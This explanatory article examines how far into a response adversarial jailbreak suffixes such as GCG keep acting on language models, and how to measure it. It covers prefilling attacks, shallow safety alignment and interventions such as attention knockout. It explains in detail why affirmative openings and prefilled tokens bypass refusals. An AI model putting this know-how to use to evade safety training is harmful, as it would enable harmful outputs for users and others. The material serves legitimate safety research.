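# How deep into a response adversarial suffixes keep influencing language model outputs

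## What an adversarial suffix is and what "depth" means

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by automated search, that someone adds to the end of a request so that a safety-trained language model answers what it would otherwise refuse. The string usually looks like gibberish to a human reader. Zou and colleagues made the technique widely known in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and most later studies of suffixes use GCG or a method built on it. Small changes to a suffix can stop it from working. In *SMOOTHLLM* (2023), Robey, Wong and colleagues changed about a tenth of the characters in suffixes that worked on two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, and for some kinds of change the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

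Researchers agree that adversarial suffixes work but disagree about how long their effect lasts. A model writes its answer one small piece at a time. A suffix might change only the first few words, with the rest of the answer following from them, or it might still be influencing the model's choices several paragraphs later.

### How a model writes a response

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of 100 tokens to 75 English words. The running example below is token 200 of a response, which falls about 150 words in, near the end of a second paragraph.

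Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … yₙ are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, … yₙ₋₁)

The prompt x, including the suffix, appears in every factor, so it can directly affect tokens well past the first sentence. But every factor after the first also depends on the response tokens already written, so an early choice can shape the rest of the response even if the model makes no further use of the prompt. The debate over depth is about which of these two dependencies explains the suffix's influence on later tokens.

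In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that successive layers update. Attention moves information between tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attention head as reading from the state of one token and writing to the state of another. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so once the model has processed a token, that token's representation never changes, as Hugging Face's *Caching* explains. Software can therefore store two vectors per token per layer in what is called the KV cache: a key, which helps determine how much attention the token receives, and a value, which is the information later tokens copy from it. When the model computes token 200, it uses the cached keys and values from everything earlier in the conversation.

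Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in fixed formatting tokens that mark who is speaking. In many formats, the last few of these tokens mark the start of the assistant's turn, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows. The tokens between the user's message and the response are called the template tokens. In a suffix attack, the order is therefore request, suffix, template tokens, response.

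This order matters because attention runs only backwards. The suffix cannot change the model's states at the request, which comes before it, but it can change the states at the template tokens, which come next. A model's assessment of a request is unusually easy to read from those states. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found strong signals of harmfulness there across several model families.

### Refusals, and what GCG optimises

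In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a vast corpus, and it comes out with no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency through further training. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods: fine-tuning on example answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank answers and training favours the kind they rank higher; and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without the reinforcement learning step.

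The resulting refusals can be very formulaic. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two small open chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. These first few tokens are the response's opening.

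GCG aims at the opening and at nothing else. Write x for the request, s for the suffix and a for an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is", usually followed by a restatement of the request. The search looks for the s that makes

log p(a | x, s)

as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product above into a sum with one term for each token of a. No term refers to anything the model writes after that.

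An attacker wants the full answer but optimises for its opening, which anybody can write without knowing the rest. Qi and colleagues report that researchers found this target easy and efficient to optimise. In ordinary text, a sentence that starts "Sure, here is how to" goes on to say how to, and a model that conditions on its own words will usually continue the same way. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traces GCG's objective to the observation that supplying an affirmative opening by hand is often enough to get a harmful answer.

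In prefilling, the user supplies the first tokens of the response by hand and the model continues from them. It has innocent uses. Hugging Face gives the example of starting a reply with the first characters of a data file so that the model stays in that format. Anyone who runs an open model can prefill it, but commercial access is narrower. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's interface rejects prefilled final turns starting with the Claude 4.6 models, though earlier models still accept them. For the question of depth, prefilling matters mainly as a research tool, because it provides the opening without the suffix.

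The stand-in can fail in two ways. Sometimes the model produces the opening and then refuses anyway, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found enough responses like "Sure, I'll help you. I cannot" to give them their own category. They also found that many suffixes had effects beyond the objective, raising the success of attacks in which the opening was already prefilled. So the depth of a suffix's effect cannot be inferred from the objective used to find it. The objective determines which strings the search keeps, and a string kept for its effect on the first five tokens may have other effects too.

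The usual measure is the attack success rate. Robey and colleagues define it over a set of request-and-suffix pairs. A judge scores each response 1 if it is objectionable and 0 if not, and the rate is the average score. The result therefore depends on the judge. Some early work only checked whether the response contained the affirmative target string, which is useless for studying depth because it counts "Sure, I'll help you. I cannot" as a success. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 assess the outputs instead. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a trained classifier that grades the response from 0 to 1, and counted 0.65 or more as success and 0.35 or less as failure.

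Better judges still make mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that gibberish suffixes may confuse a model into hallucinating responses that common judges then mark as harmful. If so, the error would exaggerate any advantage a suffix appears to have over plain prefilling, one of the comparisons the debate over depth relies on.

Another limitation is the size of the models. Qi's group worked mainly with models of about 7 billion parameters, and Ben-Tov's group did most of its analysis on a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The leading commercial systems are far larger, and how much of the findings carries over to them is an open question.

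### Three ways to reach token 200

Suppose safety training has taught a model to refuse questions about folding paper cranes. A user asks how to fold one and adds a suffix, S. The model replies "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane" and starts on the steps. By token 200, it is explaining how to fold the crane's neck. It could continue to the next fold, or it could stop and say that it should not be discussing cranes. S might affect that choice in any of three ways.

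The most obvious is *direct influence*. When the model computes token 200, its attention heads give weight to the cached keys at the positions of S and copy the corresponding values. The suffix then works much like a standing instruction in the prompt, which the model attends to again at each step. Blocking attention from the response to S stops this influence.

*Stored influence* begins before the model writes anything, when it processes the template tokens and attention copies information from S into their states. States that would normally have encoded the crane question as forbidden now do so weakly or not at all, and they stay in the cache for the rest of the response. At token 200, the model may not attend to S at all but still draw on the template tokens that S altered. In that case, deleting S from the cache at this point would change nothing.

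With *carried influence*, the model's internal record of S is irrelevant. S caused the reply to begin with "Sure", which led to the first fold. The context now holds 199 tokens of half-finished instructions, and their most likely continuation is the next instruction. A model that had never processed S would be just as likely to write the next fold if its reply were prefilled with the same 199 tokens.

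S can also influence later tokens through the cached states of earlier ones, a path that fits none of these descriptions neatly. The model wrote token 40 with S in context, so the cached state at token 40 may hold information copied from S, and token 200 can attend to that state. This is best counted as direct influence on token 40 that is then passed to token 200. If a researcher deletes S halfway through the response but keeps the cached states of the response so far, this influence remains. Recomputing those states from the text without S removes it.

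The routes can also operate together, and in some cases any one of them might be enough. Researchers can hope to measure how much each contributes at a given position.

### Two depths that are easy to confuse

Throughout this literature, "shallow" and "deep" describe either how far into a response safety training changes a model's behaviour or how far into a response a suffix changes it.

The comparisons behind them are different. Let h be the part of a response written so far, and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For alignment depth, researchers compare two models on the same text, the safety-trained one and the base model it came from:

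D( p_aligned(· | x, h) ‖ p_base(· | x, h) )

For suffix depth the natural comparison uses one model and two prompts, with the suffix and without it:

D( p_aligned(· | x, s, h) ‖ p_aligned(· | x, h) )

Each quantity can be tracked at every position in the response. In the second, h is the same on both sides, so carried influence cancels out, leaving direct and stored influence combined. If a suffix worked only by changing the opening, this second quantity would be large over the first few tokens and close to zero afterwards, even if the answer stayed harmful to the end.

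The depth of a model's safety training doesn't determine how deep a suffix's influence goes, or vice versa. If safety training changes only the first few tokens, a suffix needs to change only those, but it may do more. A model whose training reaches deep into the response might still be jailbroken by a suffix that acts briefly, if it shifts the model's state enough at the start. Ben-Tov and colleagues call GCG's mechanism shallow, but they mean that the critical flow of information runs from the suffix to the template tokens just before the response. This is stored influence, and the cached state is as available at token 200 of the response as at token 1.

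There are three competing views of how deep a suffix's influence goes. The first is that the suffix only has to change the opening, because safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens (Qi's group calls this shallow safety alignment) and the opening then shapes the rest of the response. The second is that the suffix acts before the response starts by weakening the refusal direction, an internal signal that largely determines whether the model refuses. The third is that the suffix keeps acting throughout the response, suppressing a refusal that might otherwise return partway through.

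Anyone building a filter has to assume one of these views, knowingly or not. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) proposes a defence that acts only at the opening, by making the model begin with the first token of a refusal. If the first view is right, that should be enough, because the model will continue the refusal just as it would have continued complying. If altered states persist in the cache, or the suffix still draws attention at token 50, the model may start to refuse and then answer anyway.

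Other defences cover more of the response. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can stop a response while the model is still writing it, separately from any refusal by the model itself. A monitor that reads only the response text never takes the suffix as input, and its builder needs to know how soon harmful content appears. A monitor that relies on the model's internal states is harder to get right, because the suffix may have altered those states. Its builder needs to know how long they stay altered, which is again the question of depth.

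"Early output" has become ambiguous for models that reason before they answer. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, every response from that model can start with blocks of reasoning, whose text the interface leaves empty by default. The first tokens such a model generates may therefore be hidden reasoning, and the "Sure" or "I cannot" that a user sees may come hundreds of tokens later.

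## How the depth of a suffix's influence can be measured

Researchers can use five methods to measure how far into a response a suffix keeps influencing the model. Per-token KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions differ with and without the suffix. A prefilling curve plots how often the model keeps complying after a researcher supplies the first k tokens of its response. Attention knockout and activation patching alter the model's internal states to trace how the suffix affects the output. In a removal test, the researcher deletes the suffix partway through a response and lets the model continue. The removal test is the most direct method, but nobody seems to have published one.

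### Per-token KL divergence

The quantity wanted is the suffix-depth comparison from the previous section. Written for token t, with y₍<t₎ for the response before it, it is

D_t = KL( p(· | x, s, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | x, y₍<t₎) )

To measure how deep a suffix's influence reaches, a researcher lets the model write a response y with the suffix in place, feeds the same y back through the model without the suffix, and compares the two next-token distributions at every position. The difference is in nats if it is computed with natural logarithms. A difference of zero means that the suffix has no effect on the next-token distribution at that position.

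Holding y fixed is essential because, if each prompt produces its own response, one may begin "Sure" and the other "I cannot", and everything afterwards will differ for that reason alone. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, makes the same point about internal states, which may differ between two freely written runs because they retain information about the prompt or only because the text is different. Comparisons of how strongly two responses register on an internal "harm" direction can have the same problem. When small models wrote freely, Xiang found that a simple classifier could still identify the language of the prompt from the text 512 tokens in, with accuracy above 0.8 where chance was 0.5. The generated text was preserving the language, since when Xiang forced the same text after both prompts, the trace of the prompt's language in the internal states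 faded about as fast as the trace of a single changed word.

It also matters who wrote y. *Prompt Baking*, a 2024 paper on training a prompt's effect into a model's weights, uses the chain rule of probability to split the divergence of a whole response into per-token terms. *Prompt Baking* (2024) has a general prompt where the suffix stands here, but the identity carries over:

KL( p(y | x, s) ‖ p(y | x) ) = Σ_t E[D_t]

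The expectation is over responses that the model writes with the suffix present. If y comes from another source, the curve still describes the suffix's effect on that text, but its sum is no longer the divergence between the model's response distributions with and without the suffix.

D_t can also be used outside jailbreak research. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) uses the same construction to find which parts of a context a model relies on, by comparing predictions from the full context with those from a shortened one. It treats KL as a better measure than the change in the log-probability of the actual next token, because many other continuations may also be plausible under the model.

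The closest measurement to a D_t curve on ordinary prompts comes from Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*. They had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B write 100-token poems on 1,089 animal topics, then re-scored the same tokens under a reworded request for a poem and under a prompt asking the model to rate the poem. They measured the absolute change in each token's probability, which is simpler than KL. The change averaged 0.034 for the rating prompt and 0.010 for the reworded request. The effect of the rating prompt shrank as the poem grew, halving about every 84 tokens on their fitted curve (confidence interval 38 to 98). In two of the five models they tested, the curves for the two kinds of prompt did not converge.

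A study of suffixes should include a comparison like the reworded request in this design. Any change to a prompt shifts the predictions somewhat, so D_t for an adversarial suffix means little unless it is compared with D_t for a random string of the same length.

A falling curve needs the same caution. Xiang compared pairs of prompts followed by identical human-written text in models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Beyond the first layers, the difference between the internal states fell roughly as t^(−α), with α mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, the difference at token 200 is about a quarter of that at token 20. Xiang attributes the fall to dilution. The prompt has a fixed number of tokens while the context keeps growing, so the prompt's share of the attention shrinks. If that holds for suffixes, D_t would tend to fall for any suffix, including one that works by acting throughout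 the response. Whether it does hold is uncertain, because Xiang's continuations were encyclopedia passages unrelated to the prompts, while a jailbroken answer is closely related to its prompt.

Most published curves of this general shape measure alignment depth instead, by comparing a safety-trained model with its base model without using a suffix. Qi and colleagues computed theirs on harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a more recent variant, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measures how much safety training lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses, up to position 128. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 after standard preference training and 9.0 after the paper's own method, which presents training examples in order of difficulty.

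Such curves show how much resistance safety training creates at each position, and so how much a suffix might have to overcome there, but they cannot show whether the suffix is what overcomes it. Kumar and colleagues tested GCG suffixes on their models in a separate experiment, which recorded only attack success. Their suppression curve would be the same whether a suffix acted only on the opening or on every sentence.

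### Why a small divergence can matter

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that adding the suffix to the earlier request about folding a paper crane has two effects. It makes the model much less likely to open with a refusal, and it makes a compliant response slightly less likely to turn into a refusal at each later token.

| | Probability without suffix | Probability with suffix | KL divergence |
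|---|---|---|---|
| The response opens with a refusal | 0.95 | 0.10 | about 2.4 nats |
| A compliant response turns to refusal at a given later token | 0.02 | 0.005 | about 0.008 nats |

The attack counts as a success if the response opens compliantly and then continues for 100 more tokens without turning into a refusal. If the suffix affected only the opening, a compliant response would stay compliant through those tokens with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. If the suffix also affected the later tokens, the probability would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61. The suffix produces a compliant opening 90% of the time, so the attack's overall probability of success is about 0.12 without the later effect and 0.55 with it.

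The KL column treats each step as a choice between two outcomes, refusing and carrying on. At the opening the sum is

0.10 log(0.10/0.95) + 0.90 log(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.4

and at each later token it is

0.005 log(0.005/0.02) + 0.995 log(0.995/0.98) ≈ 0.008

The later effect multiplies the success rate by more than four, but the opening's value is about 290 times as large as the later value. On a plot that showed both, the later part of the curve would be indistinguishable from zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the suffix had stopped influencing the output by the second token.

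KL gives this impression because it compares outcomes at a single step, where a turn to refusal is rare with or without the suffix. The attack succeeds only if that rare event doesn't happen at any of a hundred steps. Summed over 100 tokens, a KL of 0.008 nats per token comes to about 0.8, a third of the value at the opening. The influence can also be measured by how much the suffix raises the log-probability of the compliant text itself. The increase is log(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.9 at the opening and 100 × log(0.995/0.98) ≈ 1.5 over the rest, so about a third of the total comes late. Late influence can therefore matter even when the D_t curve is flat.

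Comparing aligned and base models can also miss small per-token differences that add up over a response. Suppose that a safety-trained model switches to refusing with probability 0.02 at each token, and its base model with probability 0.001. The divergence is about 0.04 nats per token, which looks negligible next to a large peak at the start of the response. Over 100 tokens, though, the safety-trained model would keep complying 13% of the time, compared with 90% for the base model.

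Under Xiang's theorem, a prompt's effect on the next token shrinks towards zero as the fixed text grows longer, provided the model meets certain conditions. But the theorem bounds the effect at one step at a time, and the sum of these bounds grows without limit. As Xiang notes, the result neither rules out a cumulative influence across steps nor shows that there is one.

The example assumes the same chance of turning at every token, which is unlikely in a real model. A real model seems more likely to turn at the end of a sentence or a step than in the middle of a word. If so, averaging D_t over many responses would flatten a few informative peaks.

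The example also assumes that the software samples tokens according to their probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would never choose a refusal whose probability is 2% or 0.5%. *ProvenAI* (2026), which studies how much retrieved documents affect a generated answer, proves that if a model gives its top token a probability of at least 1 − ε, removing part of the context can change the top token only if the divergence at that step is at least 2(½ − ε)². With ε = 0.1, that is 0.32 nats, some forty times the later effect in the example. The paper also gives a case in which the divergence is about 0.09 nats and the output stays the same. A moderate D_t can therefore leave the greedy answer unchanged, while even a small one can matter under sampling. Ben-Tov and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, which makes their results reproducible but would tend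 to hide slight changes in the chance of a late refusal.

### Prefilling curves

A prefilling curve measures a model's behaviour instead of its probabilities. The researcher starts the response with the first k tokens of a harmful answer y, samples a continuation from p(· | x, y₍≤k₎), and asks a judge whether the result is harmful. The curve plots the attack success rate against k. Qi and colleagues used the same GPT-3.5 answers as for their KL curve, and found that the success rate rose quickly with k.

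Because the prompt contains no suffix, any success comes from the text already in the response, so the curve is a good measure of carried influence. If a five-token opening were enough to make a model comply every time, a suffix would not be needed after token five. If the opening works only some of the time, the curve does not show how a suffix makes the model comply in the remaining cases.

To answer that, we can plot a second curve with the same k tokens fixed and the suffix present. The gap between the curves at a given k is the combined effect of direct and stored influence. In the invented example, once the opening is fixed, the model complies 13% of the time without the suffix and 61% of the time with it, so prefilling exposes an effect that barely shows in the KL. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured one point of this comparison when they added GCG suffixes to prefilled attacks. Their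 baseline replaced the suffix with a row of exclamation marks, so that its position wasn't left empty.

A prefilling curve can rise even when the model's chance of refusing at each token stays the same, because a longer prefill leaves fewer tokens at which it could refuse. In the example, the model without the suffix has a 2% chance of switching to a refusal at every token. If the researcher fixes only the opening, the model completes the remaining 100 tokens without refusing 13% of the time. If the researcher fixes 50 more tokens, it completes the remaining 50 about 36% of the time. A steep prefilling curve is therefore weaker evidence of shallow alignment than it looks, unless the researcher samples the same number of new tokens for every k.

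A prefix written by another model may differ from what the tested model would write, which could make the tested model more or less likely to break off the answer. By k = 50, the prefix may already contain the harmful content, so a judge that scores the whole response would partly be scoring text the researcher supplied.

### Attention knockout and activation patching

Deleting the suffix from the prompt removes both its direct influence and its stored influence, so neither D_t nor a pair of prefilling curves can separate the two. Researchers have to intervene inside the model to do that.

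Attention knockout adds a mask to the attention scores. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots from images and instructions, defines the mask M_ij as 0 where token i may attend to token j and −∞ where it may not, which reduces the attention weight to zero. The study blocks access to the image at two stages, while the model is reading its input and while it is generating actions. The same division is useful for studying a suffix, because stopping the template tokens from attending to the suffix cuts off most of its stored influence, and stopping the response tokens from attending to it cuts off its direct influence.

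Ben-Tov and colleagues tested 1,000 successful jailbreaks by blocking one connection at a time in every layer and counting the share of attacks that then failed. If blocking a connection stops the model from saying "Sure", every later difference might result from the changed opening rather than directly from the blocked connection. So they repeated the test with the opening prefilled, and the connection from the suffix to the template tokens still mattered most.

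A knockout that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that has an effect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a phrase that makes a model change language. The experiment zeroed the cached keys and values at the phrase's positions in selected layers. Zeroing them only in the late layers changed nothing, because earlier layers had already carried the phrase's information to other positions. Someone who had tested only the late layers might have concluded that the phrase was irrelevant. Similarly, if blocking the response's attention to a suffix has no effect, the suffix may still influence the response through the template tokens.

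Knockouts also cause damage unrelated to the suffix's influence. Attention weights sum to one, so blocking attention to the suffix shifts it elsewhere and puts the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) notes this problem in its own use of the method, and adds that knockout can miss diffuse routes and does not reveal what information passes along the routes it finds. As a control for this damage, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how models choose between labelled options, also blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers, to test whether the particular connection matters or any interference would have the same effect. Such a control is especially important when every case begins as a successful attack, as in Ben-Tov's knockouts, because any damage can then only lower the success rate.

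To test whether dilution causes forgetting, Xiang strengthened attention to the prompt in a small trained model. The decay exponent α in the last layer fell from 0.65 to 0.25, but the model's predictions also got 16% worse, as measured by perplexity. As a control, Xiang strengthened attention to an equally long stretch of later text, which made predictions 10% worse but lowered the exponent only to 0.53. Without this control, the whole drop to 0.25 could have been attributed to damage to the model.

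Xiang found that raw attention weights, such as those from token 200 to the suffix, are an unreliable substitute for the intervention. In trained models, the first token and delimiters within the prompt receive a lot of attention but carry no information specific to the prompt.

Activation patching tries to repair a failed attack by copying in internal states from a successful one. This tests whether the information carried along a route is sufficient for the attack to succeed, whereas knockout breaks a successful attack to test whether the route is necessary. Ben-Tov and colleagues used 300 pairs of attacks, each pair sharing a request. They copied the outputs of the attention layers at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed run, then extended the copied region into the response a few tokens at a time.

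If a patched run complies, that doesn't show how far into the response the altered states had influence. The template tokens come immediately before the first word of the response, so patching them changes the opening as well. The altered states may have influenced the response to the end, or they may only have produced "Sure", which then led the model to continue complying. Fixing the same opening in both runs before patching would separate these two explanations. The copied outputs would still mix information from the suffix with information from the request, and matching the requests reduces that problem but doesn't fully remove it.

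### The removal test

A researcher can let the model write k tokens of a compliant response with the suffix in place, then delete the suffix and check whether the model continues to comply.

The result of a removal test depends on whether the researcher keeps the states that the model cached while the suffix was in the context or recomputes them without it. A proper test needs both experiments.

| What happens after token k | Influence that can still act |
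|---|---|
| The suffix stays | direct, stored and carried |
| The researcher deletes the suffix's cached states and keeps all the others | stored and carried |
| The researcher deletes the suffix and recomputes every state from the remaining text | carried only |

If removing only the suffix's own states makes the model comply less often, that drop is due to the suffix's direct influence after token k. Any further drop when the researcher recomputes the remaining states without the suffix is due to influence stored in those states. The recomputed run is a point on a prefilling curve, with the advantage that the model wrote the prefix itself.

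The three views predict different patterns. If the suffix only has to change the opening, all three runs should comply equally often once k is past the opening. If it acts through altered states that persist in the cache, deleting the suffix should make little difference until the researcher recomputes those states. If the model keeps attending to the suffix itself, deleting the suffix should reduce compliance immediately, even when every other state is unchanged.

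A fourth run can isolate the influence that passes through the cached states of earlier response tokens by keeping the template tokens' states but recomputing those of the response. The influences measured for each route may not add up to the total. If either of two routes can carry the influence by itself, cutting only one will show no effect. In Xiang's trained models, the direct part of a prompt's effect and the part relayed through later tokens partly cancelled each other, so only their sum was reliable.

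Deleting tokens from the middle of a context can itself change the output, so the test needs a control. The researcher repeats each run with a random string of the same length in place of the adversarial suffix, fixes the same first k tokens of the response, and deletes the random string at the same point. Any resulting change measures the effect of the deletion itself. The control also accounts for differences in position numbering, since deletion leaves a gap if the other tokens' states are kept, while recomputing them normally closes it.

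The researcher should repeat the procedure at several values of k, perhaps 5, 20, 50, 100 and 200, because a suffix might matter at the end of the first sentence but not the second paragraph. Each continuation should have the same number of new tokens, for the reason given above about prefilling curves. The responses still complying at token 200 are a selected group, probably including responses to the requests that the model was least likely to refuse. The fair comparison is therefore between runs that share a prefix, and a trend across values of k is less trustworthy unless every point uses the same responses.

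The judge should score only the continuation. It can see the request and the first k tokens for context, but if it scored them too, a response that turned harmful by token 50 would count as a success even if the model then stopped and apologised. It should not see the suffix, which might confuse it or reveal which run it was grading. Recording where each refusal begins would let the researcher estimate the chance that the model starts refusing at each stage, which D_t obscures.

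Researchers should sample several continuations per prefix, since greedy decoding could miss the effect entirely. If the effect is similar in size to the one in the invented example, a few dozen continuations would be enough to tell a survival rate of 0.61 from one of 0.13. Telling 0.02 from 0.005 at a single token would take several hundred samples.

No published study appears to have run this test on an adversarial suffix. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes the defence with the most similar idea, which erases tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt and checks each shortened version for harm. All the erasing happens before the model starts responding, so the defence can detect a suffix but can't measure how long it influences the response. Ben-Tov's knockouts are closer in method. Blocking the response's attention to the suffix from its first token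 onwards amounts to a removal test at k = 0 with the other states kept, but the study did not vary the point at which the suffix is removed. The obstacle is unlikely to be technical, since anyone who can run an open model can edit its cache.

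## The view that the suffix only has to change the opening

On this view, a suffix only has to get the model to write the first few words of a compliant answer, and it influences the rest of the response through those words. For this to be true, whether a safety-trained model refuses or complies must be determined mostly in the opening, and the response must then continue the way it began. Qi and colleagues argued for both claims.

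### What the opening decides

The small chat models described earlier nearly always open their refusals with a stock phrase, and larger and newer models have similar habits. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* collected 72 refusals from each of several models, and every refusal from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 began with "I".

The stock phrase that opens a refusal might not be what causes the model to refuse. To test this, Qi and colleagues started the responses of models that had no safety training with such phrases. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 instructions in their HEx-PHI dataset. The rate fell to 14.4% when its response started with "I apologize" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer phrase reduced the rate for the base version of Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%.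 Base models are trained on text that contains many refusals, and people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to give the instructions. A developer could therefore make a base model look almost as safe as a chat model by training it to start with a few words of refusal.

Real safety training seems to take much the same shortcut. Along the text of harmful answers, the chat models' predictions differed from their base models' far more over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues blame the training data. Human writers don't naturally produce examples that give half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning the model earns its reward on responses it wrote itself, and if these nearly always open with a refusal, it almost never pays a penalty for how it would have continued a harmful one. They give a limiting case. Let h₁ be the first token of a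 harmful answer and h₍>1₎ the rest. Training could produce

p(h₁ | x) = 0 and p(h₍>1₎ | x, h₁) = 1

The whole answer then has probability 0 × 1 = 0, so the model passes every ordinary test. But anyone who can supply h₁ gets the rest of the answer.

Prefilling tests this view by starting the model's response with the first tokens of a harmful answer. Without prefilling, Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered the study's instructions harmfully. It did so 42.1% of the time with 5 tokens prefilled, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the rise comes within the first five tokens, as the view predicts. The plateau fits the view less well, since 43% of attempts failed even with 40 tokens of harmful text. Some of those failures were probably not refusals, because the study counted an attempt as successful only if GPT-4 gave the response the highest of five harmfulness scores.

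Newer small models follow an opening more readily than Llama 2 does. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prefilled the target openings that come with AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests used in the original GCG paper. GCG tries to elicit openings like these, so the experiment shows their effect without a suffix. Human raters judged the results.

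| Model | Attack success rate with the target opening prefilled |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% |

For three of the four models, then, the opening alone is nearly enough. But success also depends on how much of the opening the model receives. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Bach and colleagues prefilled only the first four tokens of each target, and the success rate was 47.5%. Unlike "Sure, here is a", a full target usually restates the request, which commits the response to a particular answer.

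A fine-tuning experiment also supports this view, by limiting changes to the opening instead of forcing them. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, it answered 88.9% of harmful instructions. They then added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. A weak penalty at every position barely lowered the rate, to 86.2%. A strong penalty on the first five tokens, with the weak one on all the others, lowered it to 4.6%. The training could still change most of the response almost freely, but the model kept refusing because the strong penalty had preserved its first five tokens.

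The text that determines how a response continues doesn't have to be a stock phrase. *ShallowDefend (2026)* trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before it replies. Overwriting that decision could make the reply either safer or less safe.

### From openings to suffixes

GCG optimises only for the opening of the response. This makes sense if nearly all of the model's resistance is in the opening. If safety training affected the whole response equally, the model could write "Sure, here is" and still refuse in the next sentence. Qi and colleagues conclude that objectives of this kind work because they exploit shallow alignment.

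The same account covers an attack without a suffix or prefilling. The attacker leaves the request unchanged, samples many responses under different randomness settings, and keeps the most harmful. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this worked for 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions. Presumably, some responses happen not to start with the usual refusal and then continue without one. The prompt contains no adversarial text to keep the response harmful, so the model can evidently complete a harmful answer without it. But the attack can succeed even if most compliant openings turn into refusals, because the attacker keeps only the most harmful of many samples. The result is therefore little evidence of how often a compliant opening leads to a complete harmful answer.

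### Why the rest might follow

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the term "autoregressive consistency" for a model's tendency to continue a response in the direction it has already taken. They derive shallow alignment from this tendency, arguing that it explains both why a harmful answer keeps going and why safety training never taught the model to stop it.

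Their starting assumption concerns the base model. Take a harmful prompt x with a response y, which may be a refusal or a harmful answer. For any small ε there is some position t_c after which the base model is nearly certain of each next token:

p_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₍≤t₎) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

A near-certain prediction is hard to change. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities p. The matrix of derivatives of those probabilities with respect to the scores is A = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and its size satisfies

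‖A‖² ≤ 1 − ‖p‖² < 2ε

When one token has almost all the probability, small changes in the scores barely move anything. If C bounds how fast the scores change as training adjusts the model's parameters θ, then

‖∇_θ p‖ < C√(2ε)

In supervised fine-tuning on refusals, each token after t_c therefore contributes at most C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the gradient used to update the parameters. A similar bound holds in direct preference optimisation, for both the preferred refusal and the dispreferred harmful answer.

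The theorem extends this from one training step to K of them. Each step leaves the late predictions slightly less certain than before but still close to certain, so the next step's effect on them is small too. Given smoothness conditions and a low enough learning rate, the aligned model ends up within a chosen tolerance δ of the base model at every late position:

‖p_aligned(· | x, y₍≤t₎) − p_base(· | x, y₍≤t₎)‖ ≤ δ for all t > t_c

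Training has then changed how responses begin and left the base model's way of continuing them intact, including its way of continuing harmful ones.

It is doubtful that this assumption describes real models well. Lyu and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. As they expected, the probability of the actual next token rose steeply over the first positions and then levelled off, but it did so at values they describe as around 0.5. They call this a soft version of the assumption, since ordinary language offers many ways to say the same thing. However, at ε = 0.5 the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound implies no suppression.

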